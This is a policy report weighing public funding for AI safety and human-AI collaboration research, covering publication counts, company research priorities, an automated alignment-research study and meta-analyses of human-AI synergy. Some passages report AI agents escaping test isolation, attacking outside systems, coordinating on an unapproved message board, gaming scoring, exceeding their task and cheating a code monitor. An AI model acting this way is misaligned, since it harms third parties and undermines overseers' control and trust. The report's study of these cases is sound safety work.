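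Iluobe and Selvan reject the luxury-good argument partly because some of the harm has already happened. Altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, and OpenAI reported attempts to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. They add that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, where infrastructure, state capacity and languages differ. Countries that adopt AI late therefore face risks that neither they nor the exporters have studied.

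This reply holds for local testing. A foreign developer might show that its triage tool works well in hospitals with full patient records, but a rural clinic that keeps few records, in a language the developer never tested, would learn little from the result. If no foreign funder has a reason to run a test there, waiting for others to pay for one will not work. Local testing could also serve the catch-up aim, because the health ministry would learn which tool to buy.

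The reply is less convincing for structural risks. Iluobe and Selvan warn of lock-in, where early choices about infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse. They note that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, so others are writing the rules. But a government that delays adoption may also be excluded, because it would have few local experts and no influence as a customer. Iluobe and Selvan propose taking part in international safety forums, which is mostly diplomacy. That requires some officials with technical knowledge, and perhaps a research programme shared between countries, but their argument does not show that a poor country should pay for frontier safety research by itself.

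### Whether reliability needs its own heading

ITIF treats reliability and security as outcomes that a good design should produce. Taufer and colleagues treat them as questions for basic research, and the White House's August strategy lists control among the subfields of AI. All three positions fit the idea that reliability and control are part of performance. A triage tool that misses heart attacks performs badly, and its developers should not need a separate safety programme to recognise that. Listing safety under a separate heading may even do harm if it encourages developers to build first and leave safety to somebody else.

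Treating safety as part of performance works well for failures that users notice and care about. It works badly for misuse, since a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network is performing well for that criminal. It also handles rare failures badly, because a tool with an excellent average score can still make occasional errors that kill people. A funder could address both problems by widening the definition of performance to include harm to outsiders and the worst cases as well as the average. Someone would then have to write those measures into each call for proposals and check that applicants use them, which is much of the purpose of a safety heading.

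Dropping a heading has also affected some subjects more than others. In the US documents since 2023, much safety work survived under other names, while human-AI collaboration mostly disappeared. One likely reason is that reliability is a property of a system, so anyone who measures the system's performance has some reason to study it. But a score for a triage tool alone will not show how well a nurse and the tool work together. A funder that doesn't want a separate heading for collaboration would at least have to require tests with real users in its other programmes.

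## Whether companies would do the safety research without public money

If companies would do the necessary safety research anyway, a government could spend its AI budget on something else. According to the public-good argument, companies will do the profitable part of this research and leave the rest. Published papers are the easiest evidence to check, though the totals depend heavily on which papers count as safety research.

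### Safety's share of AI research

The best-known estimate, that about 2% of AI research concerns safety, comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publications. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 articles on AI safety came out between 2017 and 2022, and that yearly output more than quadrupled. An update, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, gave about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, but the share was still about 2% because AI research as a whole also grew. The two periods share five of their six years, so comparing them could easily miss a recent rise. The share varies more between countries. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, safety made up 5% of AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, but 1% of those by Chinese authors.

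ETO defines AI safety research broadly. In *How we define AI safety tools*, a paper counts if its main subject is making AI systems do their intended job in real use with few harmful side effects. That includes work on bias, explanation, robustness and coordinating well with people, so some human-AI collaboration research counts as safety. The definition leaves out most research on privacy and general accuracy. To apply it, staff at ETO's parent think tank, CSET, labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept each rule that was right about at least 74% of the articles it labelled. ETO used the rules' combined labels to train a program that sorted the remaining articles. The program sometimes labels unrelated papers as safety, so ETO calls its totals estimates.

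CSET got a lower figure in 2022 with a narrower method. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, CSET identified eight clusters of closely related safety papers. The clusters held a little over 15,000 of more than 1.9 million AI papers, or less than 1%.

The amount of research that counts as safety depends even more on whether ethics is included. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) collected 6,442 papers on either subject and sorted them by keyword. It found that 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. Including ethics, as the proposal to spend a third of AI budgets on safety and ethical use does, gives more than twice as many papers as counting only those that matched safety terms alone.

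The newest count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. It covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety; ethics and fairness; general capabilities; and truthfulness, reliability and explanation. Safety's share was 0.3% in 2019, 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure leaves out one of the three conferences because it had not yet taken place.

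| Count | What it treats as safety | Papers it covers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's 2022 brief, as summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute | Eight clusters of related papers | AI research worldwide | Under 1% |
| ETO | Making AI work as intended in real use, including fairness and explanation | AI articles with English titles or abstracts, 2017–2022 | About 2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Risks from advanced or misaligned systems, with fairness and reliability counted separately | Papers at two leading conferences, 2026 | 8.3% |

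The highest figure is based on a fairly narrow definition, so the definition cannot explain it. The later date and the choice of conferences are more likely reasons. ETO's total includes a great deal of applied work, such as medical AI, which ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* estimates at roughly 10% of English-language AI research. The 1–3% estimate that Bengio and colleagues used is therefore out of date for the leading conferences, though it may still hold for the field as a whole.

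Counts also differ on what safety researchers study. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while research on attacks, defences and limits to models' abilities grew from 18% to 60%. In the LessWrong post's count, robustness to attack was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The two counts cover different sets of conferences and label papers differently. An agency would reach opposite conclusions about whether interpretability is in decline depending on which one it used.

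### What the leading companies publish

Google DeepMind had authors on 107 of the 2,328 safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Even with no overlap, that is about a tenth of the total. Most of the recent growth came from researchers with no visible link to a company, charity or programme that specialises in safety. The post does not show how many of these researchers depend on public grants, so we can't tell from it how much of the research would continue without them.

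Companies look better when safety research is measured as a share of total output, and in one study their share was higher than that of universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 383 of the companies' 2,157 papers, or about 18%, and for 795 of the universities' 6,104, or about 13%. The percentages are approximate because the two totals add up to fewer than the 9,439 papers that the study reports overall.

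But a company's publications are a poor guide to how much of its research is on safety. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He found safety's share rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, but readers pointed out that he had missed a separate Anthropic site for alignment research. They also pointed out that companies seldom publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so safety's share of publications can overstate its share of research even when every publication is counted.

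The subjects companies choose are more informative. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a report for the think tank IAPS, covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Delaney and colleagues searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, read titles and abstracts, and put each paper in the one category that fitted best.

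| Area | What the research tries to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgments, even where people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's inner workings into terms people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep behaviour acceptable on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Find out whether a model has dangerous abilities | 9 |
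| Power-seeking | Detect and reduce a tendency to gain power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report what they have learned accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build new kinds of system that are safer from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build small models with a known fault in order to study it | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting | 0 |
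| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model can do | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each area in reputation, compliance with regulation, and the usefulness of its products. Research on human feedback can make products more useful, since a technique that researchers first developed for safety turned out to make chatbots more helpful. Companies have less to gain from model organisms, because building a deceptive model on purpose may alarm the public, encourage new rules and create evidence against the developer in a later lawsuit. Failures that involve several companies' systems are hard to blame on any one company, which weakens the incentive to prevent them. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly without outside money.

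This fits the prediction that companies stop doing safety research where it stops benefiting them, but the evidence is thin. The 80 papers exclude unpublished research, and the search rules missed some relevant work, including a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents that DeepMind had already published. University researchers have not filled the gaps either. In eight years of conferences, the LessWrong post reports only 45 papers on multi-agent safety, nine on control and five on model organisms by researchers of any affiliation. Commercial incentives cannot fully explain the gaps if university researchers avoid the same subjects.

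Strauss and colleagues found a different gap, in research on how AI products behave once people use them. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, invented facts, or use in medicine and finance. By then, almost all research on bias was academic.

Some neglected areas may not merit more research, so funders also need to know where money would help. IAPS surveyed researchers on this question across 105 research areas, as O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Expert Survey*. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written relevant papers, and 53 rated at least one area. Respondents judged on a five-point scale whether solving an area's problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Each area's score, out of 25,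 is the product of its two average ratings.

Forecasting which abilities will appear as models grow scored highest, at 21.25, but only three people had rated its importance and four its tractability. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas were tests for dangerous abilities, which companies already study. Three areas of multi-agent safety ranked in the top 11, with six or seven ratings each. Of the areas in these two IAPS studies, multi-agent safety is the best candidate for public money, because companies published little on it and the few experts who rated it thought modest sums would help. Several kinds of security work, such as protecting model files from theft, scored high on importance but low on what $10 million could achieve. Developers at least have a commercial reason to protect their own files.

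### The case that companies can manage alone

Companies also support safety research by outsiders. Anthropic runs a fellowship programme, and Google DeepMind helped run a competition on removing knowledge from models, which drew entries from more than a thousand teams. Charities are another source of private money. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that 120 papers acknowledged Open Philanthropy, a foundation, while ten acknowledged the next largest philanthropic funder. This private support is substantial, but much of it depends on one donor's priorities.

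The strongest evidence against a gap is an Anthropic study from August 2026, which suggests that some safety research is becoming very cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used automated researchers, run on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model, to target ten known failures, including deception, flattery of the user, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

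Five automated researchers worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. A separate monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The method was then used to retrain a small, openly available model, with a limit of about 30 minutes on one chip, and the model was tested on three to five public safety tests. The score was the share of the gap between the model's original result and 100% that the method closed, so going from 40% to 70% would close half of the gap. A method that made the model much worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions was disqualified.

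On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test that the automated researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. At the study's rates, running five automated researchers for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 ($4 an hour each, not counting the chips), compared with $1,200 for one person working eight hours at $150 an hour.

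The comparison favours the machines, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. "Mitigate" can also mean a partial fix, and in one set of runs on flattery the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap. The study did not test whether improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly repeat submissions in the hope of a lucky score.

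For public funding, the study's more important limit is that it covered only failures that already had good tests, which the automated researchers needed to guide their work. Chen and colleagues say their method may not reach failures that are rare or unknown, failures that appear only after days of work, or research that people find hard to judge. If fixing a measured failure now costs a few thousand dollars, companies need little help with it. Trustworthy tests are scarce, and they are a shared good that a company has little reason to pay for. The study therefore strengthens the case for grants to discover and measure new failures, while weakening the case for funding fixes to familiar ones.

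### When models under test reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a security test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that staff had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

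Poor practice explains much of this. People have long known how to keep a dangerous test off the internet, so inspections or a legal duty to check the set-up would help more than a research grant.

But weak isolation explains only how the models got out, not why they attacked anyone. METR judged that the OpenAI agents mainly sought to learn how the test was scored, and found that they had coordinated on a message board nobody had approved. This combines specification gaming with a multi-agent failure, and two years earlier the IAPS mapping had found no company papers on multi-agent safety. Newer models may also be more prone to exceed their instructions. In British government tests with some safeguards switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain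 attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI later shelved a successor that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If OpenAI had had a dependable fix, it would probably have used it. The incidents therefore suggest both that poor practice allowed the escapes and that companies lacked the knowledge to prevent the behaviour.

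The companies' responses were costly enough to take seriously. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and announced a broader pause in September after another agent got round internet restrictions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Companies will evidently give up revenue for safety when a failure is public and clearly their own, but they have much less incentive to do so when harms are slow, spread thinly or hard to trace to one developer.

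Pausing development also does not in itself produce safety research, and companies change their voluntary commitments. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards in February 2026. Seven months later its chief executive promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). A laboratory planning five years of work on control could not rely on such promises, or on one year's White House memorandum.

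### What outsiders cannot study alone

Public money can pay researchers, but it cannot by itself give them access to a company's files. Some safety questions depend on something that only developers have, but others can be studied without it. Delaney and colleagues note that academics can improve interpretability techniques without the largest models, and most of the experiments by Chen and colleagues used small open models.

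| What the company would share | What outsiders could then study |
|---|---|
| Its most advanced models, including unfinished versions | Whether a model hides abilities during tests, and at what stage of training a fault appears |
| Computing power | Whether a remedy that works on a small model still works on a very large one |
| Records of everyday use | How often people get harmful or false answers, and what repeated use does to them |
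| Records of tests and incidents | Why safeguards failed, and whether a company's account of the failure is right |

The Anthropic study shows why access matters. In a final experiment, an automated researcher retrained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. No university could have run that experiment, or could repeat it, without Anthropic's help. METR likewise needed records of the agents' messages to work out how they had coordinated.

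Everyday use is the hardest part for outsiders to study. Strauss and colleagues point out that a developer's own chatbot may have protections that are missing when another business builds a product on the same model. Hardly any published research shows how many of those businesses add protections. When universities do get access, the company often has to approve what they publish. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give researchers standardised access to usage data. They also suggest legal protection for both sides, because disclosure could expose a company to lawsuits. This access would also have to protect users' privacy.

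O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders subsidise access to frontier models. A subsidy would help a team that could not afford enough queries or computing time, but not one that needed usage records or an unfinished model that the company does not sell. A government could obtain such material by law, or require access to it when buying AI systems. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could also see much of it, but other scientists would learn from it only if the companies let the evaluators publish unfavourable results.

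## Whether research on human-AI collaboration improves results

Suppose a person judges 70 of every 100 cases correctly, and an AI system judges 85 correctly. When they work together and the person makes the final decision, they get 80 right. The pair does better than the person alone, so there is augmentation, but worse than the system alone, so there is no synergy. A study that compared the pair only with the person would show a gain of 10 cases, but not that the system alone would have got five more right.

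To see how the pair loses those five correct answers, suppose both partners are right about 60 cases, only the system is right about 25, only the person is right about 10, and both are wrong about the other five. If the pair keeps every answer on which both are right, its result depends on the 35 cases where only one is right. Someone who always knew which partner to believe would get 95 cases right, and someone who tossed a coin would get about 77 or 78. The pair got 80, so the person chose correctly in only 20 of the 35 cases, slightly better than chance.

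Over-reliance means accepting a system's wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting its right advice. The person in the example might accept 7 of the 10 wrong answers and reject 8 of the 25 right ones. They would then correct three errors and create eight by overruling the system. When a system is more accurate than the person, the pair outperforms it only if the person corrects more errors than they create.

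Research on human-AI collaboration includes work on interfaces, training and rules for handing over tasks. Testing whether it increases the benefit people get from AI requires comparing two ways of working with the same system. Trials that compare people with and without AI show only whether AI itself helps. The argument for making collaboration research a priority depends mostly on the first kind of comparison, which is much rarer.

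### Experiments with older AI systems

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The review started with 5,126 papers and kept 74 that reported how well people performed alone, the AI system alone, and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions, so the analysis combined 370 effects.

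The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. Human-AI pairs did much better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but somewhat worse than the better partner alone, with an average g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

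It mattered a great deal which partner was better alone. Where people outperformed the AI system, the average for synergy was 0.46, and where the system outperformed people, it was −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with tasks from one study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
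| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI system's advice on it. If so, human-AI synergy will become harder to achieve as AI systems overtake people at more tasks.

Synergy also varied with the kind of task, averaging −0.27 when participants chose between fixed options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effects came from creative tasks, too few to distinguish their average from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The difference may have arisen because creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying an idea and the AI system filling in routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the system each made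 the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

These averages have several limits. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so other arrangements might do better. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither partner can do alone. Comparing a pair with the better of its two partners is slightly unfair to the pair, because in a small experiment the partner with the higher score may partly have been lucky. The largest limit in 2026 is that most of the systems were not generative AI, which writes text or code.

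### Experiments with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since pooled experiments with generative AI only, in *AutoAnalysis*. Their AI agents search for new papers, decide which ones qualify, extract the numbers and update the averages. By 26 October 2026 the collection had 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
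| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Pair against person alone | 0.64 (370 effects) | 0.53 (1,955 effects) |
| Pair against the better partner alone | −0.23 (370 effects) | −0.35 (171 effects) |

People again did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The figure for synergy is lower than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so this is not good evidence of a decline. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the figure rose to −0.20.

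Fewer than 9% of the effects in the new analysis come from experiments that also tested the AI system alone. The rest come from experiments that could show whether people did better with the system, but not whether the system would have done at least as well without them.

The figure for augmentation may also be a little too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. This pattern can appear when researchers do not publish small studies with disappointing results, although a statistical check for missing studies found none.

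The agents that collected the data could have made mistakes too. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had a model from a different company check another 30. That model's decisions matched 90% of those based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no wrong figures among the effects it reviewed. These audits are small, but many errors would have to skew the results in the same direction to produce a pattern that matches the 2024 one.

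Average synergy is still negative, but this is weak evidence that years of research on collaboration have achieved nothing, partly because the better partner has been improving. In the example at the start, the system made 15 errors, of which the person could correct 10. If the system made only five, even a perfect partner could correct no more than five, and a few mistaken corrections would cancel the gain. Most of the experiments also compared working with AI to working without it, and did not try to improve how people and AI work together.

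Vaccaro and colleagues warn that results vary too much for the pooled averages to predict reliably what would happen in a particular use. Some of the earlier experiments tested doctors, while others tested students or people paid to do small online tasks. In the newer analysis, this last group gained less from AI than other participants. A hospital that wants to know whether its nurses improve on a triage tool's results would have to test those nurses with that tool.

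The averages also reflect only what the experimenters measured, usually accuracy, speed or quality. Suppose a nurse working with a tool makes the results slightly less accurate overall but catches the one error in 1,000 that would have killed a patient. The hospital might reasonably keep the nurse involved, even though the experiment would show negative synergy.

### What happened to software developers

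Some of the most detailed recent evidence about real work comes from software development. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for METR with 16 developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers listed 246 tasks from large open-source projects on which they had worked for five years on average. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with then-current versions of Anthropic's Claude.

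In a trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Earlier experiments had found that AI made developers faster, by as much as 56%. Becker and colleagues point out that developers in the experiment that found the 56% gain wrote a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles much of the models' training data. Their own participants worked on mature projects that they already knew well and that had strict quality standards. The trial therefore provides little evidence about beginners or new projects. It was also small, the confidence interval for the increase in completion time with AI ran from 2% to 39%, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before.

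In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reported results for 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither figure is clearly different from zero.

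METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. The missing developers and tasks were likely to be those that AI would have sped up most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside re-analysis, estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions its author chose to favour a large effect.

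A company's own records avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI for a study. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that each engineer completed. The study measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed.

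A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with use. The company came close to its goal only in the tenth month. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The extra pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. But developers were not randomly assigned to use AI. Early adopters were already far more productive than the rest, and the AI models improved during the same period. The company also placed no limits on AI spending, so He and colleagues treat the gain as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

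With more code to check, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more of the code than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. They may have relied too much on the automated review, or the changes may have needed no comment. Developers reversed or repaired changes at about the same rates as before, which favours the second explanation, although some faults take longer to appear.

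A much larger set of usage data suggests that the same thing happens elsewhere. In a study of over 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School, tools that write code alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, the researchers blamed "human bottlenecks" in the later stages of the work. The study shows how much the apparent gain depends on the stage measured, although it was not a randomised trial.

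The newest figures come from METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours to speed up a model-training script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. METR describes notes like this one as unpolished. The 1.8 figure compares two models, so it does not measure the gain over working without AI or how much people added to what the model could do alone.

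### Whether explanations, feedback and training change the gain

The developer trials evaluate the tools, but a funder judging research on collaboration needs to know whether changing how people use the same tool improves their results. Most work on this question has studied explanations, the reasons a system gives for its advice.

The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor ratings of the system's confidence made a significant difference on average, and suggested that researchers pay less attention to both. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with greater augmentation.

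Even that improvement could conceal more over-reliance. An explanation might persuade people to accept more advice of every kind, right or wrong. If the system is usually right, accuracy will still rise. The table returns to the 35 cases in which just one partner was right, again with invented figures:

| What the person does | Right advice accepted (of 25) | Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | Total correct (of 100) |
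|---|---|---|---|
| Decides as in the original example | 17 | 7 | 80 |
| Finds the explanations persuasive | 22 | 9 | 83 |
| Accepts all advice | 25 | 10 | 85 |
| Learns to recognise the system's errors | 22 | 3 | 89 |

Persuasive explanations raise the number of correct answers from 80 to 83, but the person catches one of the system's 10 correctable errors instead of three. Only the person who learns to recognise errors does better than the system. A funder that looks only at accuracy could reward research that makes people worse supervisors. Funders should therefore also ask how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

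Telling people the correct answer after each case, known as outcome feedback, can help them recognise errors. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice or outcome feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with outcome feedback.

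Berger and colleagues then compared average synergy, again measured as Hedges' g, in conditions with and without feedback. Each range in brackets has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the model.

| Conditions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Those in which the AI explained its advice | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

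Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly negative synergy. With feedback, average synergy was positive, though the range includes zero. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the system is. In the three studies with data on each case, participants learned to follow a system that outperformed them, but only when they had useful signals to learn from.

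If this is right, explanations may have performed poorly partly because of how the experiments were designed. Someone who sees 30 explanations and never learns which advice was wrong is unlikely to learn to recognise a bad explanation. A nurse who uses a triage tool for a year and later hears what happened to the patients might do better than the participants.

But the evidence is weak. Only 24 effects come from combining explanations with feedback, and the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Feedback may also be hard to provide in real work. A radiologist may not learn for months, or ever, whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour.

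Another approach is to tell people in advance where a system is weak, and at least one experiment supports it. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by their group member Tobias Rieger and co-workers, titled "Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task". This is the right kind of test, but a result from one control task does not establish that a briefing would help nurses or programmers.

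Dividing the work between a person and a system may help more than improving the system's advice. If the system handles the parts it does better and the person handles the rest, the person doesn't have to decide case by case whether to rely on the system. In 2024, only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance, and their average synergy was 0.22, which is compatible with no effect. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with greater augmentation and synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Researchers may also have divided the work mainly in tasks that are easy to divide.

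Practice might matter too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' gains from AI were much smaller at first, and their output doubled only after about nine months of use. They may have needed time to learn how to work with AI, in which case training could shorten the process, but the models may also have improved. After strict adjustment for changes that affected everyone in the same month, output rose by an estimated half rather than doubling. That gain is still large, but the developers chose how heavily to use the tools, so the estimate does not measure how much formal training would achieve.

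### What a funder should pay for

The evidence is fairly strong that AI helps people at many tasks, but only suggestive that research on collaboration increases the gain. This is a reason to pay for experiments before paying for a large programme to spread particular interfaces or training courses. A funder could also get more from studies that it already supports by making three requirements:

- Researchers should test the AI system alone on the same tasks. This usually costs little, and without it nobody can tell whether the person helped.
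- They should measure performance directly and not rely on what participants report, since METR's developers believed AI had saved them time when it had cost them time.
- They should follow the work to its end, including review, because a tool that saves one person an hour may cost a colleague more.

A funder should also be ready to accept that people add nothing to some tasks. If errors would do little harm and the system is clearly better alone, the research may still be useful by showing that the organisation can move its staff to other work.

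The most informative experiment with current agents would give every participant the same agent and vary only how they work with it. Nobody would have to work without AI, so the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial should be much less of a problem. METR's November pilot already has most of what this experiment needs, with a fixed task, a fixed amount of human time and random assignment, but its organisers varied the model and let people use it as they liked.

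The tasks should be ones that agents complete fairly often but not reliably. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's own agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. Agents succeeded alone in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model. A rule for handing over work could be based on such differences.

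The experiment could randomly assign people to one of three groups:

- **Usual practice.** Participants share the work with the agent however they like.
- **A handover rule.** The agent works alone on the kinds of step that it usually completes, while the participant does or closely checks the kinds at which it often fails.
- **Practice with feedback.** Before starting, participants judge a series of the agent's past attempts and learn after each one whether it had succeeded.

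The researchers would also run the agent alone on every task, to test for synergy. They would plant a few errors in its work and count how many each group caught and how often people redid correct work. Graders would not know which group had produced each result.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial with beginners that is a good example of how to test whether human-AI collaboration improves results. The researchers registered their design in advance, used independent judges and fixed their statistical plan before they learned who had received which kind of help. The paper explains that such trials are needed because a model's high scores on tests of biological knowledge do not show whether a beginner can get useful answers from it and carry them out by hand.

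Human time and the agent's running costs should be counted in one budget, because a method that saves an hour of work but uses thousands of dollars of computing may not be worthwhile. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more for the money, and above it the person does. For six models working on faster ways to train a small language model, the estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. Repeating the calculation for people and agents working together would show whether a pair ever achieves more than either alone for the same money.

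The cost of the experiment depends on the size of the effect it has to detect. For two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *g* at the usual 5% significance level requires about 15.7/*g*² people per group. Berger and colleagues estimated that synergy was 0.34 higher in studies with feedback than in studies without it, though the true difference could be close to zero. Detecting a difference of 0.34 would take about 136 people per group, or 408 across three groups. Paying each of them $150 an hour for eight hours would cost about $490,000.

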